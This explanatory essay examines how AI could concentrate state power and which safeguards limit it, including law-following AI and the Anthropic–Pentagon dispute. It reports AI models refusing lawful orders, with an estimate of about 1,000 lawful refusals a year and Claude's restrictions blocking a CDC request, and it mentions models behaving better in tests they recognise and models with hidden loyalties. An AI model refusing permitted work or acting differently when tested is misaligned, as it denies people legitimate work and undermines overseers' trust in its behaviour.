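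Surveillance can work even when it is crude. *AI is neither the autocrat's silver bullet nor democracy's death sentence*, from the Peace Research Institute Oslo, argues that facial recognition and movement tracking have made it much harder for dissidents to organise anonymously. The Carnegie Endowment (2026) describes how, after a clip of Xi Jinping talking about immortality spread abroad, a user of the Chinese app WeChat sent a colleague a joke about it that never arrived. A filter can block a known phrase without any deep understanding of public opinion.

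### AI for courts, journalists and legislatures

AI could help the people who oversee leaders even more than it helps the leaders, because oversight bodies are usually short of staff. Suppose a parliamentary committee gets 200,000 pages about a failed programme. At two minutes a page, reading them would take four people about a year. An AI agent could sort them in about a day and point to the 300 pages where officials contradicted one another. The committee could then read those pages itself. A journalist or a defence lawyer could do the same with far less money than a ministry has.

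AI agents can also leave a fuller record than people do. An official may forget a phone call or deny it, but software can store every instruction it receives. If the head of the hospital group told an agent to change the count of cancelled operations, an auditor might later find the exact wording and time of the instruction.

Courts and legislatures can use AI to examine an institution's records only if they can obtain them. The Pentagon's inquiry into the Minab strike was nearly finished for months while lawmakers waited for it, and a language model could not have analysed findings they had not received. The person who controls an institution's AI agents may also control the agents' records. Many scandals become public because an employee knows that a document exists and tells someone where to look, which is less likely in an office with few employees. AI is therefore likely to strengthen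 courts and legislatures that can already compel disclosure, and to do much less for those that can't.

### What has already changed

There is much better evidence about staff losing discretion than about coups. By 2002, system designers had taken over decisions from caseworkers in some large agencies, and Dutch officials later had to handle risk scores without knowing what produced them. *From Democracies to Autocracies* (2026) compares AI systems under different kinds of government and finds recurring features that help authoritarian control, including centralised data, gaps in oversight and too much reliance on automation. These features also appeared in democracies and didn't necessarily depend on accurate or advanced AI.

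A case from China shows how few people such control can require. In 2022, customers of several rural banks in Henan province planned to protest because they couldn't withdraw their money. According to Anastasopoulos and Lian, local officials reportedly turned the customers' Covid health codes red, which stopped them from travelling. Without the health-code system, the officials would have needed police at stations and on roads, and some of those officers might have had savings in the same banks. However, the scheme became public and damaged trust in the system.

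No known coup has relied on an AI workforce, and nobody has publicly shown that a government is using a system with a hidden loyalty to one person. No state has stopped needing its citizens' taxes because of AI. These scenarios remain forecasts, based on a plausible account of why leaders need other people and on assumptions about AI systems that don't yet exist in the required form.

*How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) sets a useful standard for forecasts of catastrophe or permanent loss of control. Showing that power would be concentrated isn't enough, and a forecast must also explain why the available means of correction would fail. Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar explain this well for soldiers and civil servants, whom machines could replace. Their case is less complete for courts, foreign governments and regional authorities, which a leader can't simply replace with machines. Kulveit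 and colleagues explain why the motives of all these bodies might weaken together, but they have little evidence yet of how fast this would happen.

The events in Seoul involved no AI workforce, but they are relevant to the forecasts. South Korea had been a democracy for 37 years, and its president still tried to use the army against parliament. The attempt failed partly because a colonel could ask what a flight was for and withhold permission until he got an answer. Automating a post like his reduces an institution's staff count by one, as does automating the job of a clerk who never sees such an order, so the count doesn't show whether this kind of check has been lost.

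## Which safeguards limit concentrated power, and how well they work

Colonel Kim could delay the helicopters over Seoul because they needed his permission and he was free to withhold it. Safeguards on AI are meant to give someone similar power over an organisation that has automated much of its work. They can limit which data the organisation may combine, require a person's approval before it makes a decision, or let outsiders examine and reverse what it has done.

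### Limits on what data may be used for

A purpose limit stops an agency from using records for a purpose unrelated to the one for which it collected them. The US Privacy Act of 1974 generally forbids federal agencies to disclose a person's records without her written consent. One exception is a "routine use", meaning one compatible with the original purpose. Each agency writes its own list of routine uses and can add to it by publishing a notice and taking comments for 30 days.

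Compliance has been poor where an agency moved data before a judge could review the transfer, as when Medicaid records went to ICE and then to Palantir.

In February 2023, Germany's Constitutional Court ruled that a law in the state of Hesse allowed police to search across databases without a serious enough reason. The police were using Palantir software for these searches, and the databases also held records on people who weren't suspected of anything. The court gave Hesse until the end of September to change the law. Hesse rewrote it and continued to use the software.

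Purpose limits slow coordination. The Privacy Act requires a written agreement before agencies match benefit records by computer, and the agreement lasts at most 18 months unless they renew it. Nine agencies that all wanted to match records could need 36 agreements, one for each pair, and the agencies would miss some fraud while they waited.

### Human approval that can stop a decision

European Union data-protection law gives people the right, with some exceptions, not to be subject to decisions that seriously affect them and that software makes alone. Companies can try to comply by having someone click "approve". Uber told the Amsterdam Court of Appeal that its staff had reviewed the software's findings of fraud before the company locked drivers out of their accounts. In April 2023 the court found that this human review had been little more than symbolic.

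Approval is a real check only if the reviewer has enough time, can see evidence that the software didn't supply, and can refuse without being punished. The people who reviewed the target at Minab may have lacked both the time and the independent evidence. An organisation can test reviewers, like trainees, by planting errors, and it should record what happens to people who often refuse.

Human review takes staff time. Suppose a benefits office makes 10,000 decisions a week and a proper review takes 12 minutes. Reviewing them all would take 50 full-time staff, while reviewing only the 1,000 that refuse or cut a benefit would take five. Reviewing only these decisions lets through some payments the office shouldn't make, but it protects people who would lose their income by mistake.

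### Records that outsiders can inspect, and appeals

In 2018 Congress required the FBI to record every search it made for an American in data from Section 702, a foreign-surveillance programme. Justice Department lawyers audit these searches and report violations to a special court. An opinion the court released in May 2023 revealed more than 278,000 improper searches, including searches for protesters and donors to a congressional campaign.

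The FBI had by then changed its search tool and tightened its rules. Government figures show that searches for Americans fell from almost 3 million in the year to November 2021 to about 119,000 in the following year. Around 1.9 million of the earlier searches came from one investigation of a cyberattack, so the improvement was smaller than it looks. But without the records, nobody outside the FBI would have known how many searches broke the rules.

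AI agents can keep fuller records than people do, but a leader who holds the only copy can delete it, so an outside body should receive a copy immediately. Having auditors review the records is expensive, even though storage is cheap, and a complete log of military instructions would be very useful to a spy.

Appeals protect individuals. Since the Supreme Court decided *Goldberg v. Kelly* in 1970, American welfare offices have had to offer a hearing before they stop a person's payments. If an office wants to stop payments to 1,000 people who each receive $400 a week, and hearings take six weeks, it pays out $2.4 million in the meantime, some of which it owed anyway.

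A right to appeal can fail in practice, as it did in Michigan. Between 2013 and 2015, the state's unemployment agency used software to accuse people of fraud. The agency later reviewed 22,427 of the software's findings and reversed 93% of them. Claimants had 30 days to appeal, but the agency sent many of the notices to online accounts that people no longer checked, and some learned of the accusation only when the state took money from their wages.

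### AI systems that refuse unlawful orders

All these safeguards rely on people who can see what the institution is doing. *Law-Following AI* (Cullen O'Keefe and co-authors, 2025) proposes building a safeguard into the AI agents themselves. An agent would be loyal to the person it works for but would refuse illegal instructions. This requirement would apply first in high-stakes settings such as government, and to the most important laws, such as core parts of constitutional and criminal law. It would block the simplest route to an AI-enabled coup, in which an AI workforce obeys whatever its leader orders.

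Older proposals of this kind required programmers to translate laws into code. O'Keefe and his co-authors argue that language models can now read and reason about laws as they are written. They also propose that the law place duties directly on AI agents, much as it does on companies.

Somebody still has to decide what the law means when a president and a court disagree. If an AI agent follows the government's lawyers, the president can appoint lawyers who agree with him. If it predicts how judges will rule, it will sometimes be wrong, and judges disagree with one another. A more modest rule would have the agent refuse only plainly illegal orders. In doubtful cases, it would ask for the order's purpose, record the answer and refer the order to an independent lawyer.

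Developers can test whether a model refuses illegal orders by giving it pairs of orders that differ in one legally important fact, such as whether the police have a warrant. The tests should include claims of an emergency and illegal plans split into 50 harmless-looking tasks for 50 agents. A model may behave better in a test it recognises than in real use, so testers also need records of real refusals.

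Even an accurate system would refuse many lawful orders. Suppose a ministry's AI agents receive a million orders a year, 100 of them illegal. If the agents refuse 99% of the illegal orders and 0.1% of the lawful ones, they will refuse 99 illegal orders and about 1,000 lawful ones. One lawyer spending half an hour on each refusal could review them all in about 14 weeks. That is manageable in an office, but in a battle even a half-hour delay may be too long.

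The main political objection is that a private developer would gain a veto over an elected government by training these refusals into the model. O'Keefe's proposal partly answers this objection because the limits would come from public law. The objection applies more strongly to a company that adds its own limits, and the Pentagon raised it against Anthropic in 2026.

### Anthropic and the Pentagon

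US defence and intelligence agencies began using Anthropic's Claude in 2024. According to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, the terms of use for the Pentagon allowed activities such as offensive cyber operations but always barred mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. The Pentagon didn't treat these limits as a danger at first. It gave Anthropic a top-secret clearance after 18 months of vetting, and in July 2025 it awarded the company an agreement worth up to $200 million.

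That autumn the Pentagon asked for a new term that would permit "all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of its restrictions but kept those two. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued in emails that Claude wasn't reliable enough for lethal autonomous warfare, and that AI enables forms of surveillance that existing law wasn't written to address. He offered to help the Pentagon move to another supplier. In January 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered that every Pentagon AI contract include an "any lawful use" term.

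The Pentagon's main concern was control over operational decisions. Emil Michael, the under secretary who handled the talks, wrote that Anthropic had claimed a role in approving them. He later said that at a December meeting, Anthropic's leaders had said the Pentagon would have to call them in real time for an exception to either limit. He also objected that an Anthropic executive had questioned the use of Claude in a military operation. Amodei told the Pentagon before it took action that the company had no objection to that use.

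On 24 February Hegseth told Anthropic's leaders that their concerns were "understandable", but gave them three days to accept the new term. If they refused, he would declare the company a supply chain risk or use the Defense Production Act to compel it to provide Claude without the limits. Judge Rita Lin later pointed out that the first threat implied Anthropic was a danger to national security, while the second implied it was essential.

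Amodei publicly refused on 26 February. The next day Hegseth accused Anthropic of trying "to seize veto power over the operational decisions of the United States military", and the government began cutting the company off. No American company had been designated a supply chain risk before, according to Mayer Brown's *Anthropic Supply Chain Risk Designation Takes Effect* (2026).

### Two courts, two answers

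Hegseth had used two laws, so the dispute went to two courts. In California, Lin ruled in August that the government had unlawfully retaliated against Anthropic for its public criticism. The evidence showed that the company couldn't see the Pentagon's prompts, and couldn't alter a model or shut it down after delivering it. Michael had warned in March that Anthropic might switch Claude off during an operation. A week later he dropped that claim and instead described a risk from future updates. He had written "I think we are very close here" to Amodei in an email about a new contract on the morning after Hegseth signed the designation.

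The federal appeals court in Washington, by contrast, upheld the other designation on 25 September by two votes to one. In April it had refused to suspend the measure, weighing what it called a "relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company" against the military's needs in wartime (Clearinghouse, *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*).

In his majority opinion for the D.C. Circuit in *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026), Judge Gregory Katsas relied on the restrictions that Anthropic trains into Claude. These restrictions had more than once stopped Claude from doing what government users asked. The California record describes one instance at the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, which was using the ordinary commercial model. Anthropic worked with the agency to fix the problem.

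Katsas also rejected the retaliation claim, because Anthropic had argued for limits on AI for years without being punished and the Pentagon acted only after the company refused the contract term. Reason's *Anthropic’s “Supply Chain Risk” Designation Stemmed from Its Refusing to Agree* (2026) adds that the dissenting judge, Karen LeCraft Henderson, didn't address the free speech question because she found that the law didn't authorise the designation.

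The rulings conflict less than they seem to. The law in Lin's case covers sabotage by "an adversary", while the law in the Washington case covers "any person" who might manipulate a product. Lin also focused mainly on whether Anthropic could interfere after delivery, while Katsas gave weight to restrictions built in beforehand. Anthropic could have trained Claude to refuse some tasks even if it had no way to switch it off.

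Lin's ruling blocked the government-wide ban and the order that barred military contractors from any business with Anthropic, according to Reuters' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026). The Washington ruling still lets the Pentagon exclude Claude from its own systems and from contractors' work on them. Its effects may spread further, since lawyers quoted in Law360's *What Anthropic Security Ruling Means For Gov't Contractors* advised contractors to consider whether to stop using Anthropic's products entirely.

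On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case. Frazier (2026), in *Why Anthropic Is Asking for a Rehearing En Banc*, criticised the majority for relying on a dictionary when Congress's own words suggested the law was aimed at other threats. The request was still pending on 20 November, when Morse (2026) predicted in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?* that the court would grant it. Since 2018, the full court has reversed rulings that favoured the executive in three major cases.

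### Whether a supplier can act as a check

Anthropic's two limits on the Pentagon's use of Claude were contract terms that the company had no technical means of enforcing. If an officer had used Claude to track Americans, Anthropic would probably not have found out. The limits worked only as long as the Pentagon chose to respect them or someone inside reported a breach.

Refusals trained into a model avoid this weakness because they work even when the developer can't see the order. But the appeals court accepted such restrictions as grounds for calling a supplier a security risk. Katsas took seriously what he called "the deeply sobering prospect of overly constrained AI models shutting down unexpectedly". His reasoning might also apply to a model that refuses only illegal orders, since a commander can't be sure in advance which orders it will treat as illegal. Congress could remove this legal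 doubt by requiring the models the government buys to refuse illegal orders.

A buyer can also switch to another supplier. Hegseth told Anthropic that he had many other suppliers who had never raised its concerns, and OpenAI announced an agreement with the Pentagon on the day the ban began. Amodei told his staff that the safeguards in that agreement were "safety theater", though he was criticising a competitor that had just won the business. The court records don't show that Anthropic's refusal prevented any particular use of AI.

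Anthropic also told the California court that the measures taken against it after its refusal could cut its 2026 revenue by several billion dollars. In its request for a rehearing, the company argued that the Washington ruling exposes other American companies to punishment if they refuse Pentagon demands, as Law360's *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban* reports.

The government has a strong argument that elected officials should decide how the military fights, but that argument doesn't show that they may punish a company for declining to sell. Anthropic's lawyer told the appeals judges that the government could choose not to buy the model if it didn't meet the government's needs, according to Bloomberg's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label* (2026). Lin likewise held that the Pentagon was free to choose another supplier.

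Anthropic's open refusal and lawsuit may have been most useful for the publicity they brought. Voters and members of Congress can now read what the Pentagon asked for and why the company objected. Congress could write both limits into law or reject them. If it enacted them, the term "all lawful uses" would exclude the forbidden uses, whichever company supplied the model. A supplier can expose a dispute and delay a decision, but a legislature is better placed to settle it.

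### Competition, portable data and access for overseers

Competition protects an institution from depending on one supplier, but it makes any single supplier's refusal less effective. Suppose each supplier has an independent 90% chance of refusing an illegal request. With one supplier, the chance that it agrees is 10%. With six, the chance that at least one agrees is 1 − 0.9<sup>6</sup>, or 47%. Competition therefore works better as a safeguard if the law sets the same minimum limits for all suppliers.

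Competition law is also slow. The US government sued Google over its dominance of internet search in October 2020. In September 2025, a judge ordered Google to share some data with competitors but didn't break it up. The cost of a given level of AI performance falls severalfold each year, so a remedy that takes five years may apply to a product that is no longer in use.

Data portability rules can work sooner than legal action against a company because they don't require proof that it broke the law. The EU's Data Act has given customers rights to move between cloud providers since September 2025, and is due to ban switching charges from January 2027. These rights make it easier to move files, but they don't help staff change their habits or replace a shared data model built around one supplier's software. If replacing a ministry's system would cost $120 million, including $30 million to move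 the data, free transfer would still leave a cost of $90 million. Keeping a second supplier ready lowers that cost, but the ministry must pay for two contracts and two sets of training.

Courts, auditors and legislatures also need AI to examine how the executive uses its own. In August 2025 Anthropic and the General Services Administration (GSA), which buys technology for the US government, announced an agreement to supply Claude to all three branches. But when Trump ordered agencies to stop using Anthropic's products, the GSA immediately suspended the company's models on a shared government platform. An oversight body that gets its AI through the executive could lose it in the middle of an investigation. It would be safer with its own budget and contract, even if it paid more.

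### The White House Accord

The newest American safeguards apply to the companies that build AI. On 29 September 2026, companies and President Trump signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a set of voluntary commitments that the law firm Arnold & Porter describes in *What's In A Name?* (2026). "Super Intelligence" is the administration's term for all AI.

Reuters reported on 3 December that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX had agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by 31 December. Minimum standards for the companies' internal controls are due a month later, by 31 January 2027, so the companies may have to hire auditors before the standards exist.

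A good auditor inside an AI company could look for hidden loyalties and check who has access to the strongest models, two of the dangers in Forethought's account of coups. But the commitments Reuters described don't limit how a government may use a model. They don't cover the two uses in the Anthropic dispute, domestic surveillance and autonomous weapons. They also don't cover target selection, the joining of federal databases or automated decisions about benefits. Palantir, which supplies Maven, isn't among the six companies.

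### What the safeguards cost and who could remove them

| Safeguard | Main cost | Who could remove or weaken it |
|---|---|---|
| Purpose limits on data | Extra agreements and some missed fraud | Congress, or an agency that adds a "routine use" |
| Human approval | Staff time and slower decisions | The manager who sets the workload |
| Logs open to outsiders | Auditors' time and a risk of leaks | Leaders who give orders outside the logged system |
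| Appeals | Hearings, and payments while they last | A legislature or agency that shortens the deadline |
| Law-following AI | Lawful orders refused or delayed | Whoever controls the model's training |
| A supplier's own limits | Lost sales, and disruption for the customer | The customer, by changing supplier |
| Several suppliers | Duplicate contracts and training | The buyer, or suppliers that merge |
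| White House Accord | Auditors and safety staff | The companies or the White House |

Removing a protection from an act of Congress takes a public vote, which gives opponents time to organise. A requirement for human approval is much easier to weaken, because a manager can halve the time reviewers have for each case by doubling their caseload, without changing any rule. Retraining a model to obey unlawful orders could be even harder for outsiders to notice. If governments come to rely on law-following AI, independent testers will need the right to repeat their tests after every update, on the version officials use.
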